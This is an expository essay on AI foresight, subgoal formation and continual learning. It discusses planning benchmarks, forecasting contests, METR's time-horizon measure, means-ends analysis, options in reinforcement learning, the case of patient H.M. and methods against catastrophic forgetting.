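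Human-level foresight requires more than looking as many moves ahead as people do, which machines could do decades ago. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining enormous numbers of positions, and AlphaGo later combined search with neural networks to beat one of the best Go players. People look only a modest number of moves ahead, but they can do so on a very wide range of problems, including ones for which nobody has written down the moves. They can also split a long plan into parts, so someone who looks five moves ahead at a time can plan much further than that.

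### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but there is evidence that they can look further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by studying Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular ideas. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit".

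An active feature might have no effect on the writing, so the researchers interfered with it. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", though this didn't rhyme. The planned word was therefore shaping the words before it, which satisfies both parts of the definition of foresight. Few of the animal experiments offer evidence this direct, because researchers can't directly change which food a jay is imagining.

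This foresight covers only one line of verse. The model also controls the outcome, since nothing can stop it from writing "rabbit" at the end of the line. A person planning a picnic has to deal with weather and guests that don't follow the plan. The experiment doesn't show how a model represents events that it can't control or that are thousands of steps away.

### Plans that a program can check

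Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench in 2022 to test longer plans. Many of its problems involve stacking blocks. The model receives the starting arrangement, the desired arrangement and rules such as moving only one block at a time. It must then list the moves, and a program checks whether they work. A disguised version replaces the names of the actions and conditions with meaningless or misleading words but keeps the same logic. A model that plans by logic should do equally well on both versions, whereas one that relies on having read about blocks should do worse on the disguised one.

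The language models of 2022 and 2023 did badly even on the ordinary block problems, while roughly three-quarters of the people in a small comparison found a plan that worked. In September 2024 the same research group reported that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 98% of the ordinary problems but only 53% of the disguised ones. It solved about 24% of problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. A year later Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA, a well-established conventional planning program, on a set of standard planning problems. Disguising the names still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it lowered the scores of earlier models. These results are consistent with *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-5 the point for planning.

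These results refute the general claim that language models can't plan. The drop in scores on disguised problems shows that familiar words helped, but familiar words help people too, and there is no human score on the disguised version for comparison. A more important limitation is that these tests give the planner every rule and the goal in advance, and nothing unexpected happens while the plan is running. The planner never has to find out what an action does, as it would in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, or notice that a plan has gone wrong.

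### What would happen if

Gong and colleagues tested foresight about a world that changes on its own. They showed models three-second videos from a car's front camera, along with the car's path, and asked about events up to 12 seconds later. Some questions were about what actually happened, such as whether the car changed lanes. Others were about what would have happened if the car had moved differently, such as turning left at a steady radius for the next three seconds. The researchers worked out the answers to these hypothetical questions from the recorded positions of the other vehicles. Experts checked 150 of those answers and agreed with 89%.

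GPT-5 had the best overall score of the models tested, at 49%. It got 93% of the lane-change questions right but only 21% of the what-if questions. Cars usually stay in their lane, so the 93% is less impressive than it seems. Two Alibaba models of very different sizes both scored exactly 97.5% on lane changes, as they would if each had answered "no change" every time. Five models scored exactly 14.43% on a question about the relative positions of vehicles, probably also because they were repeating a single answer.

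The low scores on what-if questions are more informative, because choosing a good action depends on knowing where each alternative would lead. But training models on similar questions improved their results substantially, so part of the problem was a lack of practice. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier. They only answered questions and did not have to drive, so the experiment measures how well they represent possible futures but not whether they would brake.

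### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests cover a much wider range of events, including elections, wars and prices. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues launched in 2024, asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have met the answers in its training. It compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Contestants give probabilities, and the usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

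(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Somebody who puts 80% on an event that happens scores 0.04, and somebody who puts 80% on one that doesn't scores 0.64. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

In the first results, superforecasters clearly beat the best model, which did about as well as the public. By October 2025 the best model was ahead of the public but still behind the superforecasters. Adjusted for question difficulty, the scores were 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. The organisers extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to catch up with superforecasters around the end of 2026, give or take about a year. The October scores come from models several generations behind the current ones, so they can't show who would win now.

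These forecasting contests are the best evidence that a machine can judge what will probably happen in the world, and they have a human baseline, which most tests of foresight lack. But they measure very little of what people do with such judgements. The answer doesn't affect what the forecaster does next, and good calibration may come from knowing how often similar events have happened rather than from working out how this one will unfold. Somebody else also writes the questions, so the contests don't test whether the forecaster would think to ask them. A shop owner whose only supplier is close to bankruptcy has to think of asking about that risk before a good estimate can help her.

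## Forming subgoals

A shop owner who realises that her only supplier may go bankrupt still has to act. She tells her assistant to find a second supplier by March. He lists wholesalers, asks for samples and compares prices. When he finds that none of them accepts orders as small as the shop's, he persuades three neighbouring shops to order jointly.

This story shows three different abilities that people call "forming subgoals". When the assistant made his list, he was dividing a stated goal into steps. When he thought of the joint order, he was inventing a useful intermediate state that nobody had mentioned. The owner's part was goal-setting, because nobody had told her that she needed a second supplier. A system can be good at one of these and poor at another. Years ago, language models could already write a respectable list of steps for finding a supplier, and they had been trained on many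 such lists. ARC-AGI-3 tests goal-setting by putting players in games without telling them how to win.

An invented subgoal can look like a mistake. A walker in fog who heads straight for a bridge may reach the stream without knowing whether the bridge is to her left or her right. If she instead heads for a point well to the left of the bridge, she knows to turn right at the water. Mountaineers call this "aiming off", and *A space of goals* treats it as an example of choosing a subgoal away from the real goal.

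### How much work subgoals save

With three choices at each step, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible 12-step plans. If the planner knows which states it should pass through after steps 3, 6 and 9, it has four separate three-step problems with 27 possible plans each, or 108 in all.

The saving depends on knowing the right subgoals. If only one path leads to the goal, a planner that guesses each of the three intermediate states from the 27 within reach has one chance in 19,683 of getting them all right. Trying every combination would mean examining all 531,441 paths again. But rough knowledge of the subgoals saves nearly as much search as exact knowledge. If the planner can narrow each intermediate state to ten candidates, it has to examine 27 paths from the start and 27 from each of the 30 candidates, for a total of 837.

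### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that formed its own subgoals. Its method, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks the most important difference and searches for an action that would remove it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same method to the subgoal.

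The Tower of Hanoi shows how this works. Three disks sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them all to peg C. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The most important difference from the goal is that the large disk is on A instead of C. It can't move to C while either of the other disks is on top of it or on C, so the first subgoal is to put both on B. To move the medium disk to B, the player must first move the small disk off it. The small disk would be in the way on B, so it goes to C.

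| Move | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Small disk to C | Frees the medium disk and leaves B empty |
| 2. Medium disk to B | Takes it off the large disk |
| 3. Small disk to B | Clears C for the large disk |
| 4. Large disk to C | Removes the most important difference |
| 5. Small disk to A | Frees the medium disk |
| 6. Medium disk to C | Removes the next difference |
| 7. Small disk to C | Finishes the puzzle |

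The third move takes the small disk off C, the peg where it has to end up. A program that accepted only moves bringing more disks to C would never make this move. A program using means-ends analysis does, because the move serves a subgoal.

The rules don't mention putting two disks on B, so in a modest sense the program invented that state. It derived the state by working backwards from a rule about when the large disk can move. The programmers still had to specify which differences mattered most. If the program had dealt with the small disk first, it would have put that disk on C and then had to take it off again.

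### Options in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the standard way to describe a reusable piece of behaviour is an option. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined it in 1999 as a triple:

(I, π, β)

The set I contains the states where the option can start. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and β gives the probability of stopping in each state. For a robot in a building, the option "leave the room" could start anywhere in the room, follow a policy of heading for the door, and stop with probability 1 in the doorway and 0 everywhere else.

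Options are fairly easy to use, because a learner can treat a whole option as one action. If the option runs for k steps, collects rewards r₁ to rₖ and ends in state s′, the learner moves its estimate of the option's value towards

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′)

The number γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less, and the last term is the value of the best option available from s′. Suppose a reward lies at the end of a corridor, ten steps away. A planner that updates its estimates one basic move at a time needs ten rounds of updates before the start of the corridor has any value, but only one if it has an option for walking the whole corridor.

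Finding good options is much harder. An environment with 100 places has 161,700 possible sets of three subgoals, and the obvious way to evaluate a set is to solve a range of tasks with it. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) point out in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that using brute force to find the best way to divide a task takes more computing than solving it. The extra computing is worthwhile only if the subgoals will be useful again, so the learner also has to guess what it will want to do later.

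Learning options from reward alone is also difficult. Option-critic, a method from 2017, learned its options and how to choose between them together, but without extra constraints the options often ended up lasting a single action, or one option handled the whole task. Reward may also be too rare to learn from. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player earns nothing until reaching a key by way of ladders and a rope, and in 2015 DeepMind's game-playing network scored zero. A year later Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues built a system that could fetch the key, but it learned to use candidate subgoals they had supplied, such as reaching a particular ladder, rather than finding its own.

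### How people choose subgoals

Correa and colleagues proposed that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the journey much longer. In their example, someone is walking from work to a post office she rarely visits. She knows the way to a café and the way from there to the post office, so she plans to go by the café. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, separates three decisions: which way to walk to the café, whether to go there first on this trip, and whether to remember the café as a possible subgoal for other trips.

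In the model, the value of planning from place s to subgoal z is the expected value of

−(length of the route) − (time spent finding it)

The planner picks the sequence of subgoals with the highest total. Suppose the direct route to the post office is 6 steps long and takes 40 units of thought to find, for a total of −46. The route by the café is 7 steps long, but finding its two halves takes only 15 units altogether, for a total of −22, so the planner picks the café route. The value of a set of subgoals is the average of these highest totals over all the trips the person might have to make.

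The best subgoals depend on how the planner searches. A subgoal halfway to the goal shortens the search for a planner that looks one step ahead, then two, then three, until it finds the goal. But the same subgoal lengthens the search for a planner that moves at random, because a random walk often reaches the goal without passing through the subgoal.

To see which places people choose as subgoals, Correa and colleagues built 30 small environments, each with eight locations connected in a different pattern. They showed the locations as icons placed at random around a circle, so distances on the screen didn't indicate how the locations were connected. During a trip, participants saw only the connections from their present location. Each person made 30 longer trips, mixed with very short ones. They then answered questions such as which location they would visit on the way from A to B, and where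 they would like to be able to teleport. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers analyzed the 806 who had navigated reasonably efficiently.

Among theories of what an ideal planner should do, the one based on how much work planning takes predicted people's answers best. A simpler rule, betweenness centrality, predicted them even better. It picks the place that lies on the most shortest routes between other places. In a row of five places, the middle one lies between four pairs of the others, its neighbours between three, and the ends between none. People may use something like this rule as a shortcut to good subgoals, though calculating it exactly would also take a lot of work. They weren't just naming the places they had visited most, because the short trips had separated the most visited places from the most central ones, and centrality predicted the answers better.

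The link between what people said and what they did was weaker. Where several routes were equally short, people had gone through the place they later named as a subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions had also suggested that setting subgoals might help. Every possible subgoal was already on the screen, so the experiment is about choosing among known places, whereas the assistant with the joint order had no list of options to choose from.

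People can divide tasks without being given a list of subgoals. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which the best route required accepting a large loss to reach later gains. People considered several branches, dropped unpromising ones and split the task into subtasks. *Learning to Decompose* reports that human-like subgoal preferences emerged in neural networks as they learned to find their way around graphs, so a preference for good subgoals may not need a special mechanism.

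### The case that AI lacks hierarchical planning

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that people and many animals plan at several levels of detail. A driver can predict where her car will be in the next few seconds from how she turns the wheel. She can't predict its exact position in half an hour, because that depends on traffic lights and other cars, but she can predict that she will have arrived. Long-range planning therefore needs a description of the situation that leaves out most of the details. LeCun objects that most methods of hierarchical planning need people to define the intermediate actions in advance, and he thinks a machine should learn them instead.

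In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun used a trip from New York to Paris as an example of forming subgoals. Getting to Paris requires getting to the airport, which requires a taxi, which requires going down to the street, and so on down to the muscle movements that lift the traveller out of her chair. LeCun accepted that a language model could produce the upper levels of this plan, because people have written about them. But the lower levels depend on the physical situation, and nobody plans them in words.

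Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, makes the same complaint using the example of making a sandwich. This includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping over the cat, but stopping if the cat gets up. Bouchard says that language models have made no progress on this or on five other basic problems. Two commenters disagreed with the general claim, though neither gave an example about planning. One cited better video models, and the other cited an OpenAI model's human-level score on Chollet's first set of puzzles.

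LeCun's argument is strong for robots but weaker for intelligence in general. A paralysed person can plan a trip to Paris, so controlling the lowest levels can't be a requirement for intelligence. His point about learning the levels is harder to answer. A model can learn from text how to divide familiar jobs into steps, such as booking a flight before packing. If the model can't work out its own steps where no such text exists, it has only the first of the three abilities.

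### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested language models on four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves to solve with n disks, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks. A program checked every move.

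On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero, and as the puzzles approached that level the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The Apple researchers suspected that river-crossing puzzles of that size were rarer in its training data.

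*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a quick reply by Alex Lawsen, argued that flaws in the test caused some of the failures. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, yet models got zero for not solving them. Models asked for very long lists of moves sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the pattern was clear. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one. He later said that the paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments more carefully that summer. A reasoning model solved solvable river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still struggled at around 8 disks, even when it could work a few moves at a time.

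Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, and the models still failed at about the same point. This makes the collapse poor evidence that models can't form subgoals, because a model that fails after being told the subgoals is having trouble carrying out the plan. Few people would write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and the study had no human baseline. The programs that Lawsen's models wrote are equally poor evidence that models can form subgoals. The programs divide the problem correctly, but many textbooks give the same division, so the models may have recalled it.

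Carrying out the plan turned out to be solvable with engineering. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small, fairly old model complete the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, they gave fresh copies of the model the rule for choosing it and had the copies vote. The researchers had already divided the task into single moves, so the model never had to. GPT-5's results on standard planning problems, where it had to find the plan itself, are better evidence that models can divide a task.

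### METR's time horizon

Most tasks don't come with a rule for the next move. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure of how long a task can be before models usually fail at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The measure doesn't count the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

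METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Each model tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls off. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

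| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, she thought this was much too low. By May, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to give reliable figures above 16 hours.

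Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

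The trend is more reliable than any single figure. In the January set, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and most of the times in the new set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't add equal difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

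METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with full instructions and a program can usually score the result. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks are lower. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. The October figures suggest a 50% horizon of two or three hours, far less than a week, although a researcher may step in for reasons other than failure.

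Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and calculates that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate the length of task that agents can do with 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google by factors of 33 and 41. He compares the forecasts with extrapolations from another index of AI capability, not with METR's own measurements, so his result counts more against the forecasters than against METR. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides some support, since none of six models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI expects of its employees.

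### Subgoals or practised routines

A model can finish longer tasks without getting better at forming subgoals. Suppose a task is a chain of familiar steps and the model does each one correctly 99% of the time. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138. Its horizon has doubled because it makes fewer mistakes, while it divides the work as before. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per unit of human time fitted METR's early results fairly well.

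METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they repeat something. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them separately. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault. Nobody can list the steps in advance, so the model has to keep choosing new subgoals as it learns what is wrong. This is fairly good evidence that current models can divide a stated goal into steps, and revise them, on tasks that take people days.

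Success at debugging is weaker evidence that models can invent subgoals, because they have seen its routine of reproducing the fault, narrowing down its cause, changing one thing and testing again many times. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length were the main obstacle, these tasks should have been about equally hard, so something else about them mattered more. Familiarity is an obvious candidate, though METR's figures don't separate it from other explanations. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

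People rely on routines too, so relying on them doesn't put a system below human level. In Correa and colleagues' theory, people keep one set of subgoals and reuse it for every trip. An experienced plumber divides up a job in the way that has worked before. The difference between reusing subgoals and inventing them shows when the usual division fails, as it did for the assistant when every wholesaler refused his order. A better test of invention would give a model and people the same familiar task, with one change that makes the standard first step useless, and compare how often they find another way. Neither METR's horizon nor the Remote Labor Index was designed to do this.

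Goal-setting looks like the weakest of the three abilities in machines, although the evidence is thin. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use, which meant deciding what was worth measuring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Designing a useful evaluation is also hard for people, and most adults would do worse than the models. A fair comparison with people would need an easier task, such as noticing that a shop has only one supplier.

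Companies still divide the work in much the same way. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

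## Continual learning and memory

A research intern who joins a laboratory in September may need every instruction spelled out. By the following summer, she knows which machine gives faulty readings, whose estimates are too optimistic and how her supervisor likes graphs drawn. Continual learning requires her to acquire knowledge and skills from her work, retain them, and keep what she knew before. Learning the laboratory's software, for example, shouldn't make her forget the statistics she learned at university.

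A system can meet two of these demands and fail the third. A neural network trained on new material usually acquires and retains it but may lose earlier skills. A language model with fixed weights can acquire a lesson during a session without risk to its earlier skills, but it doesn't retain it afterwards.

Keeping a record is different from learning from it. *Continual Learning*, an essay responding to *A Definition of AGI*, gives the example of a household robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A log would solve that problem, but the robot would learn from the log only if it used what it found there to do better work. For example, it might notice that the fern droops after three dry days and change its watering schedule. A test of learning therefore has to check whether later work improves, because questions about last week test only memory.

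Nobody can keep everything, so a learner also has to judge what will be useful. In *Prospective Learning* (2022), a group called the Future Learning Collective argue that the standard theory of machine learning leaves this out. The theory judges a learned rule h by its expected loss:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. The formula averages this penalty over cases from the same source as the training data and doesn't include time, so a learner gains nothing by keeping information for a future that differs from the present. The group's alternative, prospective learning, combines continual learning, built-in constraints that favour widely useful solutions, curiosity about facts that may matter later, and knowledge of cause and effect. A video editor would use all four if she tried a few odd clips in a quiet month, worked out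 why one did well and remembered the reason when the next election came. The group find parts of prospective learning in many animals, including octopuses that choose the right object after watching another octopus do it, but they acknowledge that nobody had measured the four abilities together.

### Kinds of memory, and patient H.M.

Psychologists divide long-term memory according to what it stores. Semantic memory stores facts, such as the editor's knowledge that her boss dislikes slow openings. Episodic memory stores events she has lived through, such as the afternoon when he rejected her first clip. Procedural memory stores skills, such as cutting in time with music, which she may be unable to explain. Prospective memory stores intentions, such as sending the finished clip on Friday. Brain damage can impair one kind and spare another, as it did in the patient K.C., who knew plenty of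 facts but recalled no events from his own life.

The best-known case of amnesia is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and the tissue around it from both sides of Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. From then on, Molaison forgot people he met and conversations he had within minutes. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 two years after it.

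H.M. could remember information for as long as he concentrated on it. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to remember the number 584. Fifteen minutes later he still remembered it, because he had been repeating a chain of sums that led back to it. About a minute after he stopped, he had forgotten the number, the sums and the fact that she had asked. Yet he could learn motor skills. Over three days he got much better at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, though each day he did not remember having done it before.

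In the 1960s H.M. had a job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. After six months of working there every weekday, he couldn't describe the place or the work. He did learn a few things over the decades, including the layout of a house he moved into after his brain surgery.

H.M. is a hard case for anyone who makes continual learning a requirement of human-level intelligence. He conversed sensibly and did crosswords, and it would be odd to say that he stopped being intelligent at 27. But he couldn't live independently. His IQ score didn't reflect this because he could answer each question within a few minutes, using what was in front of him and what he had learned before the operation. People often compare language models to him. Unlike H.M., who got better at the star with practice, a model with fixed weights can't improve a skill that way. Its advantages over him are that it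 can hold the equivalent of several novels in its context at once and reread its own notes in seconds.

### How a neural network forgets

A network with two weights is enough to show how new learning can damage old. Suppose it predicts whether the boss will like a clip, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

prediction = w₁ × joke + w₂ × guest

"Joke" is 1 if the clip contains a joke and 0 if it doesn't, and "guest" works the same way. Their weights, w₁ for "joke" and w₂ for "guest", both start at zero. The first lesson is that the boss likes clips with a joke and a guest. Training raises both weights equally, because both affect the prediction, and stops at 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the correct prediction of 1. The second lesson is that he dislikes jokes without a guest. Training now lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The network has learned the second lesson, but its prediction for a joke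 with a guest has dropped from 1 to 0.5, even though the second lesson didn't contradict the first.

The network could have learned both lessons, since weights of 0 and 1 fit them perfectly, but training on the second lesson alone did not lead it to those values. If the trainer keeps alternating the two lessons, the prediction for a joke with a guest, measured after each return to the second lesson, rises to 0.75, 0.875, then 0.94, and approaches 1.

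In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network on sums that included a 1 until it got them all right, then on sums that included a 2. After about 15 rounds of the new sums, it got none of the old ones right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Children who move on to new sums may get some old ones wrong, but they don't forget them all.

### Fast and slow learning in the brain

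The theory of complementary learning systems, proposed by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly in 1995, explains how brains may avoid this. In their account, the hippocampus stores each new experience quickly, in a pattern that overlaps little with others, so a new memory does little damage to old ones. The cortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which let it pick up what many experiences have in common. During sleep and at other times, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the cortex, mixed with older material. This has the same effect as alternating the boss's two lessons.

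In one of their simulations, a network already trained on birds and fish had to learn that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but became less accurate about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the other animals, it learned more slowly but stayed almost as accurate about them.

The theory fits H.M. fairly well. He had lost the fast system along with most of his hippocampus. He kept the general knowledge that had already reached his cortex, lost memories from the years just before the operation, and later gained facts only slowly. His motor learning depended mostly on other parts of the brain. But the cortex can't always be slow. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats that already knew where several flavours of food were buried could learn two more locations in a single trial and remember them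 without a hippocampus two days later. New information that fits existing knowledge seems to need much less replay.

Engineers use replay too. DeepMind's Atari-playing network of 2015 stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. Developers who update a language model can similarly mix old training material with the new. This prevents much of the forgetting, but they have to keep the old material and pay to train on it again. Doing this every evening for every user would be expensive.

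### Context, notes and weights

An AI system can keep a lesson in its weights or outside them. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, one step of learning looks like this:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the harness retains, e is the latest experience, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. Training changes θ, but most current agents change only s, which may include the text in the context window, notes in files and saved programs.

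The simplest method is to keep everything in the context window. The model can then compare new events with the exact words of old ones, and nobody has to decide in advance what matters. But the window fills up. An editor who hears and reads 20,000 words a day would take in 2.5 million words in 125 working days. That is over three million tokens, not counting video, while the largest windows in common use hold about a million. More context can also make a model perform worse. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, where models repeatedly play an obscure board game, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the harness summarised its context at 250,000 tokens than when it did so only once the window was nearly full. For Claude Fable 5, summarising early lowered the score by 11.9 points.

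Written notes have no such limit, and a harness can search them for whatever seems relevant to the current task. They suit facts, events and intentions better than skills, which is the point of Patel's saxophone example. But when a skill consists of giving commands to a computer, the agent can save it as a program. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, built a library of working programs this way and reused them in later tasks.

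Notes fail when the agent leaves out something that turns out to matter, when the search misses the right note, or when the note is wrong. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong note, from a game in which players combine gems to make more valuable ones. One agent combined jade and opal once, got slag, and wrote itself an instruction never to combine gems of that level or the next. This ruled out untried combinations, including one that would have worked. A correct note can also go out of date. In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), agents answered 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, which was reorganised after the first 20. Agents often kept their early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele,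 Penchala and colleagues, 2026), many models have the same weakness outside memory systems and don't reliably change a conclusion when they receive new information.

Li and colleagues found that, with the model Kimi K3, keeping complete records of earlier games led to better results than four methods of condensing them into lessons or routines. Across three models, complete records also led to slightly more improvement from early games to late ones than a method that wrote short reflections after each game, but the reflections led to a slightly higher average peak score (60.0 to 57.6). The advantage of keeping complete records is therefore small and depends on the model.

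Changing the weights has some advantages over the other methods, because a lesson in the weights takes up no context, needs no search, and can in principle include skills that nobody can put into words. But besides the risk of catastrophic forgetting, it works poorly for single facts. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements, such as that a certain woman had directed a certain film. The models could then say what she had directed, but when asked who had directed the film, they were no more likely to give her name than a random one. A model that has the same sentence in its context can usually answer both questions.

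Training can also reduce a network's ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, trained a network on a long series of tasks that each involved telling two kinds of picture apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th. They largely prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the least useful units in the network. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton believes that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" as well. The 2024 result supports that only indirectly, because it concerns a network's ability to learn new tasks rather than its memory of old ones.

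### From elastic weight consolidation to nested learning

Elastic weight consolidation was an influential early attempt to stop forgetting without storing old data. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2017. After a network learns task A, the method estimates how much each weight matters to A. When the network goes on to task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

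The first term is the error on the new task. In the second, θ*ᵢ is the value that weight i had after task A, and Fᵢ, its Fisher information, measures how sharply the network's outputs on A would change if the weight moved. The constant λ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. The second term acts like a spring that pulls each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A. With this method, a single network learned several Atari games in sequence, though it did worse than a separate network for each game.

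The two-weight network shows why the method doesn't solve the problem completely. After the first lesson both weights are 0.5 and equally important, so each F is 1. With λ = 1, learning the second lesson lowers w₁ only to 0.25 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The network now predicts 0.75 for a joke with a guest, where the right answer is 1, and 0.25 for a joke without one, where the right answer is 0. It has half learned the new lesson and partly lost the old one. This happens because the method penalizes changes to each weight separately, while the first lesson depended only on their sum. The method works better when two tasks depend on different weights.

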